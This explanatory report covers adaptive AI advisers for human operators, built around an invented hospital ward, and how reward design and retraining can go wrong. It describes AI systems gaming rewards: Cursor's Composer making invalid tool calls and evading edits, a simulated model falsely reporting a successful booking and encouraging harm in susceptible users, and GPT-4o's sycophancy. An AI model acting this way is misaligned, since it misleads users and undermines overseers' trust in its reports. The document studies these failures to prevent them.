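The accuracy policy beat constant recommendations in all four groups. In the second experiment, it also beat constant explanations and help chosen at random. Harvard's engineering school reports in a news article that people and AI together did better than either alone "in many cases". In the paper, this held for one of the two groups in each experiment.

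The article also says the system takes account of the AI's confidence, but in the experiments the software had information on whether the AI was right, and the accuracy policy mostly withheld wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. No hospital has this information, so the gains show what an adviser could achieve if it could detect all its own mistakes. Even then, participants missed much of the possible benefit. In the first experiment, those with a high need for cognition were right 59% of the time without help. If they had followed all the correct advice and still been right 59% of the time on the other cases, they would have been right about 88% of the time overall. They were actually right 75% of the time.

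The learning policy was less successful. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition answered 66% of later questions correctly after using it, compared with 56% after the accuracy policy. In the larger second experiment, they answered 62% correctly after either policy. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave people too little practice, with 15 assisted questions instead of 21, but the first result may also have been due to chance.

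### Adjusting help to trust

An operator's response to the same help can change with experience. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) object that Modiste treats this response as stable. They asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

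The software then added an explanation supporting its answer if trust was below 5, or reasons why the answer might be wrong if trust was above 8. Other groups received such explanations every time or never. Each group had 20 doctors making diagnoses or 30 other people answering science questions. Inappropriate reliance means accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice.

| Help | Reduction in inappropriate reliance | Improvement in accuracy |
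|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation when trust was low | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation when trust was high | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The study reports up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy, but these are the best results of two different interventions. They cover only cases in which trust was low or high and the person had first disagreed with the AI. Gains across all disagreements were smaller. Explaining every time was less useful, and always giving supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

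Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because those who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without an explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high.

Srinivasan and Thomason set the thresholds themselves after an earlier round of the study, so the software did not learn this policy. They also tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, but the estimates were too inaccurate to replace the ratings. Opportunistic learning would be much less convenient if a nurse had to rate her trust after every patient.

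An adviser can also help by shortening the list of options. In a wildfire game that 1,600 people played in a 2025 experiment, the system narrowed the available actions and the player chose among those that remained. Similarly, when a patient's risk is very high, a ward's software might remove the option to observe. This could prevent some mistakes, but the nurse could no longer override the adviser when it was wrong.

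### Advice that allows for adherence

Some advice works only if the operator carries out all of it. An adherence-aware adviser considers how likely the operator is to do so and gives the advice with the best expected result.

Suppose plan A has two steps and is worth 10 if the nurse follows both, but nothing otherwise. Plan B has one step and is worth 5 if she follows it and 3 if she does not. If she follows each step with probability q, independently of the others, the expected values are

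A: 10q², and B: 5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 2q.

At 60% adherence, A is worth 3.6 and B 4.2, so the adviser should recommend B. At 90%, A is worth 8.1 and B 4.8, so it should recommend A. The two are equal at about 66%.

An adviser that chose the advice most likely to be followed would recommend B at both levels, because a nurse is more likely to complete one step than two. The adherence-aware adviser chooses an option with a greater chance of failure when its result would be good enough to justify the risk.

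The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If the nurse has time for both steps of plan A on 60% of nights and for neither on the rest, A is worth 6 and beats B. Developers therefore need to know how often she completes whole plans, as well as single steps. They should also find out why adherence is low. If the second step fails because the ward has too few monitors, buying monitors could be worth more than switching to plan B. An adviser that recommends B without mentioning A would hide that problem from the hospital, and might leave the nurse believing that B was the better plan. It could avoid this by showing her both plans and explaining why it recommends the simpler one.

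### One model per operator or a pooled one

Pooling data from all the nurses gives the adviser more to learn from, but training a separate model for each nurse can fit that nurse better. Bhatt and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations based on real people's results. The table shows how far the error rate was above the lowest rate possible with the available help, for simulated users whose best form of help varied from case to case.

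| Policy | Pictures | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Personal, linear model | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Personal, similar cases | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Personalisation helped when the learning method suited the task, but on the pictures the linear version did worse than pooling.

Developers can also make a separate policy for each group of operators. Buçinca and colleagues did this by grouping people by need for cognition, measured with a four-question survey. The trait clearly affected which help was best for learning (p = 0.002), but did not clearly affect which was best for accuracy (p = 0.10). A hospital would therefore gain little from surveying its nurses unless it had evidence that the groups needed different help.

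As a compromise, the adviser can start with the ward's average as its estimate for each new nurse and move towards her own record as it grows. Suppose nurses follow 60% of recommended steps on average, and the developers give this average the weight of 20 observed steps. The adviser would start a new nurse on plan B. If she follows 9 of her first 10 steps, her estimated adherence becomes (12 + 9) / (20 + 10) = 70%, and the adviser switches to plan A. Her own record alone would suggest 90%, but ten steps are too few to rely on. The adviser also has to allow for her possibly following plan B's single step more reliably than she would follow plan A's two.

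### The cost of exploration

A bandit sometimes has to give help that it expects to be worse, and on a ward this can harm patients. In the earlier group of 100 patients with a 15% risk, nurses cannot tell which patients will deteriorate. The ward misses an average of 9 deteriorations with advice to escalate and 12 without advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the hospital would need about 1,600 patients with advice and 1,600 without. The group without advice would have about 48 more missed deteriorations.

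Learning offline moves the burden of exploration to an earlier stage. Buçinca and colleagues point out that developers can inspect an offline policy before anyone uses it. But their data came from people who received help largely at random, so the exploration still had to happen during data collection. If a ward has always shown nurses the AI's advice, its logs contain no evidence of what they would do without it.

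It is safer to test withholding advice in a simulator, although nurses may respond differently with real patients. On the ward, the hospital could restrict exploration to forms of help that it expects to work about equally well, such as giving the risk as a percentage or as a list of signs. It could also require the software to show its advice whenever the risk exceeds a certain level.

### When a model of the operator is used to steer her

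An organisation can also use a model that predicts when someone will follow advice to steer them towards decisions that suit the organisation. Buçinca and colleagues found that people with a low need for cognition opened on-request advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy policy often gave the first group advice only on request, which had much the same effect as hiding it. This protected people from mistakes in the experiment, but a hospital that wanted fewer calls could show warnings only on request so that fewer people would read them.

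Srinivasan and Thomason tested a more openly deceptive option. When trust was low, the software displayed a message for 10 seconds claiming that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not improve people's decisions. If it had, a bandit with this message among its options would have learned to use it. Training on outcomes will not necessarily remove deceptive options, so developers have to exclude them. Software trained on users' approval may also learn to influence users in whatever way wins approval.

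Noti and Chen's main safeguard is to keep the advising policy separate from the risk model. They train the risk model only for accuracy, so training doesn't reward it for exaggerating a risk to influence the person. The advising policy controls only whether the person sees the estimate, and they train it to show the estimate when it is likely to be more accurate than the person's own.

This separation keeps the estimates undistorted, but someone could still steer a nurse by choosing which ones she sees. Suppose she and the adviser initially disagree about 20 patients a week. She wants to escalate 10 whom the adviser would observe, and to observe 10 whom the adviser would escalate. If the software shows its advice only for the first 10, she will escalate less often, even though every estimate she sees is accurate. The hospital can detect this by recording her first decisions and the withheld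 advice, then comparing how often the software showed its advice in each direction. It can also let her open the withheld advice at any time, although the 21% figure suggests that some nurses would seldom do so.

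## Preventing the adviser from learning to please

An organisation can steer its operators on purpose. An adviser can also learn to steer them, without anyone intending it, when its training rewards it for getting its advice accepted.

Suppose the adviser on the invented ward also suggests a care plan for each patient's next few hours, and can write it in one of two styles. Plans in style A are short, confidently worded and close to what the nurse was already doing. Nurses accept 80% of them, and 70% are right. Plans in style B more often include something unwelcome, such as waking a patient for extra checks. Nurses accept 60% of them, and 85% are right. Within each style, nurses accept right and wrong plans equally often. A nurse who rejects a plan makes her own, which is right 65% of the time. Several plans can be right for the same patient, so rejecting a right plan is not always a mistake.

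The table applies the simple reward from Cursor Tab, 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.35 |
| Final decisions that are right | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 65% = 69% | 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 65% = 77% |

Training on this reward favours style A, although nurses make better decisions with style B. Changing the reward values would not help, because a reward of r for an acceptance and −c for a rejection averages (r + c)p − c, where p is the acceptance rate. The style with the higher acceptance rate therefore always has the higher average reward.

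If the adviser started by using each style half the time and learned by policy gradient with a step size of 1, it would use style A for 90% of plans after about 66 average updates. The acceptance rate would rise from 70% to 78%, so developers who tracked only acceptance would think the adviser was improving, but the share of right decisions would fall from 73% to 70%.

The result depends on nurses being unable to tell right plans from wrong ones. If they accepted 80% of right plans and 20% of wrong ones in either style, they would accept 62% of A's plans and 71% of B's, and the same reward would favour B. Rewarding acceptance is therefore safer when operators can judge the advice well.

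### How people rate flattering answers

Research on chatbots suggests that people often misjudge advice that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. In one of three experiments, 800 people in the United States each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set either to endorse or to disapprove of what they had done.

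People who talked to the endorsing chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described it as objective or fair. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. A liking for endorsement and a dislike of criticism would both raise the reward for telling people they are right.

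Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they examined.

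The researchers also classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on what the chatbot said against their own values, often with signs of regret. The ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer.

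A model that predicts ratings accurately has the same weakness as the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts how often users will give a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated with the rate in live use at 0.95. The paper nevertheless warns that the model would mainly reward a positive tone if used alone, and recommends combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

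Broader training may reduce the problem without solving it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Such a model scores answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to draw out disempowering answers. Selecting the answers that the model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering.

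### The GPT-4o episode

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

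Users' approval affected both the training and the decision to release. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

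The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode therefore cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

The ward example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the reward gives a weight of w to the acceptance score and 1 − w to the share of right decisions. Style A leads by 0.20 on acceptance, and style B leads by 0.08 on right decisions. A earns more overall when

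0.20w > 0.08(1 − w),

which happens once w exceeds about 29%. A change that raises w from 0 to 15% leaves B ahead. A second change of the same size brings w to 30% and puts A ahead.

### Targeting susceptible users

Users could recognise GPT-4o's flattery because so many of them received it. An adviser might instead learn to please only the operators on whom this works. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour in simulation by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

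In one task, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, users discussed problems such as drug use as they might with a therapist. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, even though its makers had already given it safety training.

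The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy task susceptible, while the others rewarded sound advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from hints in their descriptions. It encouraged those users to do harmful things and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

Averages would hardly reveal such targeting. If 2% of nurses were susceptible and their acceptance rate rose from 60% to 100%, the ward's overall rate would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. Modelling each nurse separately helps the adviser personalise its advice, but it would also help the adviser find the susceptible nurses.

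The study shows that the training method can produce targeted harm without anyone designing it. It does not show how often this happens in real products, because no real people took part. Many of the descriptions also stated fairly directly that the susceptible users were gullible, although the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed this information.

### Cursor's Composer

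An adviser can also raise its reward by avoiding situations where it might be rated badly. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to do this in two ways. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company account by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the agent on users' responses and releases a new checkpoint, or saved version, as often as every five hours. In tests on live users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The account gives no margins of error and does not specify whether these changes are relative.

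The first exploit involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never lowered its reward. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered this. They fixed the problem by including invalid calls as negative examples.

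Cursor does not publish Composer's reward, but the simple reward for Tab illustrates the effect. Under Tab's reward, an attempt with a 10% chance of acceptance earns −0.15 on average, which is worse than the 0 that a broken call in effect earns when it is discarded. If the broken call instead counts as a rejection, it earns −0.25, and the attempt becomes the better choice.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply. The developers caught this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

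#### Which exploits users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, provided the reward captures what users want. Users want to get their work done, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report.

Their own examples give this argument little support. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but this could not affect the training while the developers were discarding those cases. The developers found the clarifying questions by monitoring, and the account mentions no complaints. Monitoring can also catch exploits in simulated training. Cursor later reported that its monitoring tools had caught Composer 2.5 finding unintended shortcuts in synthetic tasks that required it to rebuild features deleted from a program. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache.

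The other studies suggest that users notice some exploits much more easily than others.

| What the adviser does | Do users notice? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leads them to act in a way they soon regret | Often | Low ratings in Sharma and colleagues |
| Reinforces a false belief | Often not | High ratings in Sharma and colleagues |
| Flatters them | Often not | Higher quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues |
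| Hides a failure they cannot see | Not at first | Good ratings from simulated users in Williams and colleagues |
| Harms a small group | Most users never see it | Targeting of 2% of simulated users in Williams and colleagues |

Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing for exploits that quickly cause visible problems, such as code that will not run. A nurse will soon notice if the adviser tells her to call a doctor who is off duty, but she may never find out if a patient she accepted advice to observe later deteriorates in another hospital.

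### Rewards that the adviser can influence

In the examples so far, the adviser exploits standards that the operator already has. Training can also reward it for changing those standards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem mathematically. Let θ_t stand for everything in a person's mind at time t that affects how she rates the AI, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI trained on her ratings as they arrive maximises

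E[Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t)],

where s_t is the situation, a_t is the AI's action and R_θt is the rating she gives in her current state of mind. The AI's actions can change θ, and with it all her later ratings.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. After three theories the total is +100, so the AI gets a higher score by converting Bob than by leaving him alone. Bob is now satisfied, although he would originally have objected to the whole process.

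Similarly, if the adviser on the ward stopped giving reasons for its recommendations, a nurse might object at first, then come to like the speed and stop checking the advice. Her later ratings would be high because her standards had changed.

Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't remove the problem. An AI that considers only the next rating has no incentive to begin a slow conversion like Bob's, but it may choose clickbait, which attracts attention now and reduces trust later. An AI that plans further ahead can take that loss of trust into account, but it also has more to gain from slow persuasion.

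Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Five of them are:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The AI may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI gives up on helping her improve beyond that, and may still influence her badly |
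| Every version of the person must prefer the result to having no AI | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

The examples are simple, and the researchers chose the ratings. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe welcome influence. A good teacher also changes what a student values, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether the influence is legitimate.

A fixed objective based on patients' outcomes avoids part of this difficulty, because a patient's deterioration does not depend on what the nurse has come to like. The weight M on missed deteriorations is more vulnerable, because if the adviser learns M from nurses' decisions and also influences those decisions, it can change the standard it is supposed to meet. The hospital's range for M limits how far that standard can move.

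### Remedies and their costs

#### Rewarding outcomes or persistence

The most direct remedy is to reward the adviser for achieving its purpose. In the care plan example, rewarding correct final decisions would favour style B, which leads to correct decisions 77% of the time, against 69% for style A. However, the difference in outcomes is smaller than the difference in acceptance, so it takes more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, the developers would need about 480 decisions with each style, compared with only about 80 to detect that nurses accept style A more often. Outcomes also take longer to observe than acceptance, and some are never observed.

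An adviser may also influence the recorded outcomes. If nurses follow its advice to check patients less often, the software will record fewer abnormal readings. A reward based on those readings would rise even if the patients were no better off. The hospital should use outcomes that are harder to miss, such as deaths and emergency transfers, but these are rarer, so learning from them takes still more data.

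Developers can compromise by rewarding advice that lasts, such as code a programmer has kept for a week, although errors that nobody notices also last. Jackson and colleagues say that the coding agent Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, and they expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as it takes on longer tasks.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the episode on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This weighting should discourage flattery that users later regret. But if Carroll and colleagues are right, it could also increase the reward for changing what satisfies users.

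#### Auditing accepted advice

Rejected advice already attracts attention because the operator has disagreed with it. Errors in accepted advice are easier to miss, so the hospital could have senior nurses check a random sample of accepted plans against the full record. In a sample of 50, they would find about 15 wrong plans in style A and 7 or 8 in style B. At ten minutes per plan, the check would take more than eight hours.

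Finding targeted harm takes longer. If 2% of accepted plans were harmful, the reviewers would need a random sample of about 150 plans to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan. They could improve their chances by sampling some plans from every nurse, and by looking first at nurses whose acceptance rate had risen quickly.

Software can review more cases, but training on its verdicts may teach the adviser to avoid detection. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from falsely reporting success, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the reviewing model was worse at recognising. Developers should therefore keep some of the audit's findings out of the training data, so that they can see what the reviewing model misses.

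#### Counting evasions as failures

The fix for Composer's broken tool calls applies to other advisers. If the ward's software discarded every case where the adviser returned an error, the adviser could improve its score by returning errors for difficult patients. Developers should keep these cases and count them as failures.

Questions and silence need more care because they are sometimes the right response. If every question counted as a rejection, the adviser would guess when it should ask. The developers could instead subtract a small penalty for each question and then score whatever follows. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 and the reward is otherwise the one for Tab. If a question raises the chance of acceptance from 10% to 60%, the average reward rises from −0.15 to 0.30, so the adviser should ask. If it raises the chance only from 60% to 62%, the average reward falls from 0.35 to 0.32,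 so the adviser should not ask. Someone still has to choose a penalty high enough to keep the adviser from pestering the nurse but low enough that it doesn't guess when it should ask.

#### Limiting each update

Developers can also limit how far training moves the model. A common method maximises

average reward − λ · KL(π, π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new version's choices π differ from those of a reference version π₀, and λ sets the strength of the limit. For the two styles of plan, the best solution multiplies the odds of choosing style A by exp(0.20/λ). With λ = 1 and an even start, the adviser uses style A 55% of the time.

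If each update uses the previous version as its reference, ten updates multiply the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, and style A reaches 88%, whereas style A stays at 55% if every update uses the original version. The limit holds back good changes as much as bad ones, so an adviser would be slow to adopt even a much better way to recognise deterioration.

Cursor's short cycle provides a different control by keeping the training data fresh. Jackson and colleagues say that training on data from older versions would increase the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops improving the objective. Developers can use fresh data to detect when a change no longer raises the reward, but not to detect that the reward itself is wrong.

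#### Keeping a separate test

To detect a faulty reward, developers need to test whether the adviser meets its intended objective, using data they never train on. The hospital could set aside several hundred past cases with known outcomes and check whether each new version still gives good advice on them, much as Singh and colleagues hold back patients' outcomes. This leaves less data for training. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who keep choosing the version with the best score are in effect training on it, so they need to keep adding new cases.

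General tests can miss a specific fault. OpenAI's test results before the GPT-4o update mostly looked good. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the harmful models, and no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' results on these tests but did little to reduce their harmful behaviour in the therapy task.

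A more specific test would show the adviser the same patient several times and change only the information it has about the nurse. If it recommends escalation to one nurse and observation to another, it may be matching its advice to each nurse's preferences. The difference can be justified if the nurses differ in how often they follow its advice. But its estimate of the patient's risk should be the same for both, and if it isn't, the developers should find out why before they release the update.

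## Preventing the adviser from learning from its own advice

An adviser can keep repeating its mistakes even if its developers train it only for accuracy, not for how often operators accept its advice. In a hospital, for example, wrong advice leads some nurses to decide wrongly. If the hospital then treats the nurses' decisions as the correct answers for training, the next version learns to give the same wrong advice.

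### How wrong advice confirms itself

Suppose the adviser on the invented ward wrongly recommends observation for patients on strong painkillers after surgery, who have a 20% risk of deteriorating. Nurses would escalate 80% of these patients without advice, but they follow the adviser in half of those cases, whether from trust, haste or self-doubt, and so escalate only 40%. The developers then retrain the adviser to recommend whatever nurses did most often for each kind of patient.

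| Decisions used for training | Share escalated | New advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted only | 80% | Escalate |
| Assisted only | 40% | Observe |
| Nine assisted for each unassisted | 44% | Observe |
| Two assisted for each unassisted | 53% | Escalate |

Nurses escalate 80% of the patients when unassisted and 40% when assisted. If a share u of the pooled decisions is unassisted, the overall escalation rate is 0.8u + 0.4(1 − u), which exceeds half only when u is above 25%. A small unassisted sample therefore doesn't help if it is pooled with the assisted decisions. If the developers analyze the unassisted decisions separately, 50 are enough to show that unassisted nurses escalate more than half the patients. The developers would expect about 40 escalations, and the chance of seeing 25 or fewer is about two in a million.

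Checking the adviser against nurses' decisions would hide the problem. Its advice to "observe" matches 20% of their decisions about these patients before release and 60% after, so the adviser seems three times as accurate although its advice has not changed. But if nurses cannot tell which of these patients will deteriorate, the loss per 100 patients has risen from 120 units (80 calls and 4 missed deteriorations) to 160 (40 calls and 12 missed deteriorations).

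*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models retrained on a growing mix of human labels and the models' own labels, and finds that retraining can improve accuracy while increasing bias. A rising overall score therefore doesn't rule out growing bias in an adviser.

Retraining also reinforces correct advice. If the first version had recommended escalation, and nurses had followed it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen observation, they would have escalated 90% of the patients and retraining would have kept the advice. The adviser's first recommendation therefore determines which answer the ward ends up with.

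### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then chooses

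θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} [ℓ(Z; θ)],

where Z is a record and ℓ measures the model's error on it. The new model is the one that best fits the data its predecessor helped to produce. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. On the ward, "observe" and "escalate" are both stable.

One of the paper's examples shows what a stable model looks like. An event has probability ½ + μx + εθx, where x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts ½ + θx. The number ε sets how strongly the prediction affects the event. Each round of retraining gives

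θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t.

If μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and θ starts at 0, its next values are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and it settles at 0.25. For cases with x = 1, the model then predicts a 75% chance of an event that would have had a 70% chance if the model had predicted 50% for everyone. The prediction is accurate, but only because the model has changed the event's probability.

Minimising the prediction error would push the model further, because the squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. At that value, the model predicts 83% for an event whose chance is now 77%. This exaggeration reduces the overall error because it makes the event more certain and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish learning from steering, and part of the improvement here comes from steering. Neither the stable model nor the one with the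 lowest error is necessarily best for patients.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the error function is smooth and curves steeply enough around its minimum, and if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the one with the lowest error. The ward's majority rule does not meet these conditions because its advice jumps from one answer to the other, so it can have two stable points. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

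Retraining may also never settle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event happens only if the model gives it a probability below 50%, so successive versions alternate endlessly between predicting a probability of 1 and a probability of 0. A warning system could alternate in a similar way if its warnings prevented harm, the next version learned from the lack of harm not to warn, and the harm returned.

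The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Nurses who change with experience break that assumption.

### Retraining on assisted decisions

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, apply these ideas to models trained on assisted decisions. In their model, a firm releases an adviser, experts decide with its help, and the firm trains the next version to match their decisions because finding the right answers would cost too much. The "collaborative characteristic function" gives the quality of the assisted decisions for each level of adviser quality. Sühr and colleagues assume that each new version is exactly as good as the decisions it learned from, so quality stops changing when people neither improve the adviser's answers nor make them worse.

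Suppose that when an adviser is right in a fraction m of cases, its users are right in a fraction 0.3 + 0.6m of cases.

| Version | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 66% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 78% |
| Eventually | 75% | 75% |

Retraining improves a poor adviser, but if the first version is right more than 75% of the time, the final version is worse than the first. Sühr and colleagues prove that quality never falls if people always do at least as well as the adviser, and never rises if people never do better. In other cases, quality can settle at any of several levels, some good and some bad, and a firm without the right answers cannot tell which one it has reached.

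This model's predictions depend heavily on its assumption of perfect learning. On the ward, assisted nurses are right about 40% of the patients on painkillers and the adviser is right about none of them, so the model predicts improvement. But the adviser sees identical records for these patients, so it has to give the same advice for all of them. If it follows the majority of the nurses' decisions, it is wrong about every one of these patients again. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect learning can lose some of the improvement people make.

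#### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues estimated the function for a real task by giving people in the United Kingdom ten knapsack problems each. Participants had three minutes per problem to choose the most valuable set they could from 18 items without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best answer exactly, so the researchers could score every decision. They analysed data from 1,289 of the 1,408 people who finished. Some participants had no help, and others saw solutions from one of six models of different quality.

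| Model shown | Model's score (share of the maximum value) | Participants' score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest | 92% | 92.6% |

Participants improved on the weakest model by about 17.5 percentage points but on the strongest by only 0.5, which could easily be chance. The researchers therefore place a stable point at about 92%. A firm that started anywhere between 72% and 92% would probably end up there, which is only slightly better than people working alone.

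The screen showed participants the values of the model's solution and their own, yet they sometimes submitted the worse one. The stable point would have been higher if they had always picked the better one. Paying for performance did not help people who worked without a model, whose average scores stayed between 88.6% and 90% whether they earned no bonus or up to 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%.

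The researchers trained all six models on optimal solutions, because training each on the previous participants' decisions would have required several rounds of experiments. They therefore did not run the feedback loop they set out to study, but inferred its stable point from the six results. They saw no decline of the kind their theory allows. When they counted only perfect solutions, they found no stable point in the range they tested. Models trained on people's choices might also repeat mistakes that people find plausible, which the next users would be less likely to correct. Unlike the participants, a nurse also has no number on her screen that gives the value of her decision.

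### When advice changes the outcome

Advice can change outcomes as well as decisions, so an adviser that learns from outcomes may still be learning from its own advice. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, describe an intensive-care model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. If the doctors believe the prediction and switch to palliative care, the patient may die, and the prediction will look correct in the record.

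One simulation of an adviser learning from its own advice used 31,269 intensive-care records from 1996 to 2019, in which about 10% of patients died. The models began with a false positive rate of about 20%, so they wrongly predicted death for about a fifth of the survivors. Whenever a simulated doctor accepted one of these wrong predictions, the software changed the survivor's label to "died" before the next update.

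When operators trusted one model completely, its false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates while its AUC stayed stable. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so it can stay the same while everyone's scores drift upwards. An adviser that recommends escalation above a fixed risk would then raise more and more false alarms, and developers who watched only AUC would miss the change.

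Without the feedback loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated, but with the loop, the updated model did worse. Errors grew more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgment. Adam and colleagues also suggest watching for a jump, after release, in the share of positive cases that the model predicted. Such a jump may mean that the model is creating its own labels, as when the ward's adviser seemed to become three times as accurate.

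Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked for design choices that slow the damage:

- The alarm threshold with the best initial F-measure gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a rate of 9% led to a better model in the long run.
- At a false positive rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they could fit the false labels more closely. At 10%, size made no clear difference.
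- Frequent updates did no extra harm if the developers kept all the old data. If they discarded it as new data arrived, frequent updates did more harm. Developers who train on fresh data in short cycles should take note.

In the simulations, human correction also limited deterioration more than a stricter threshold did. One model had a 20% false positive rate, but doctors corrected a random half of its errors. It deteriorated much less than a model with a 10% rate whose errors all became labels. Both produced about the same number of false labels at first, but doctors corrected some of the first model's most confident mistakes, whereas a stricter threshold removes only borderline ones.

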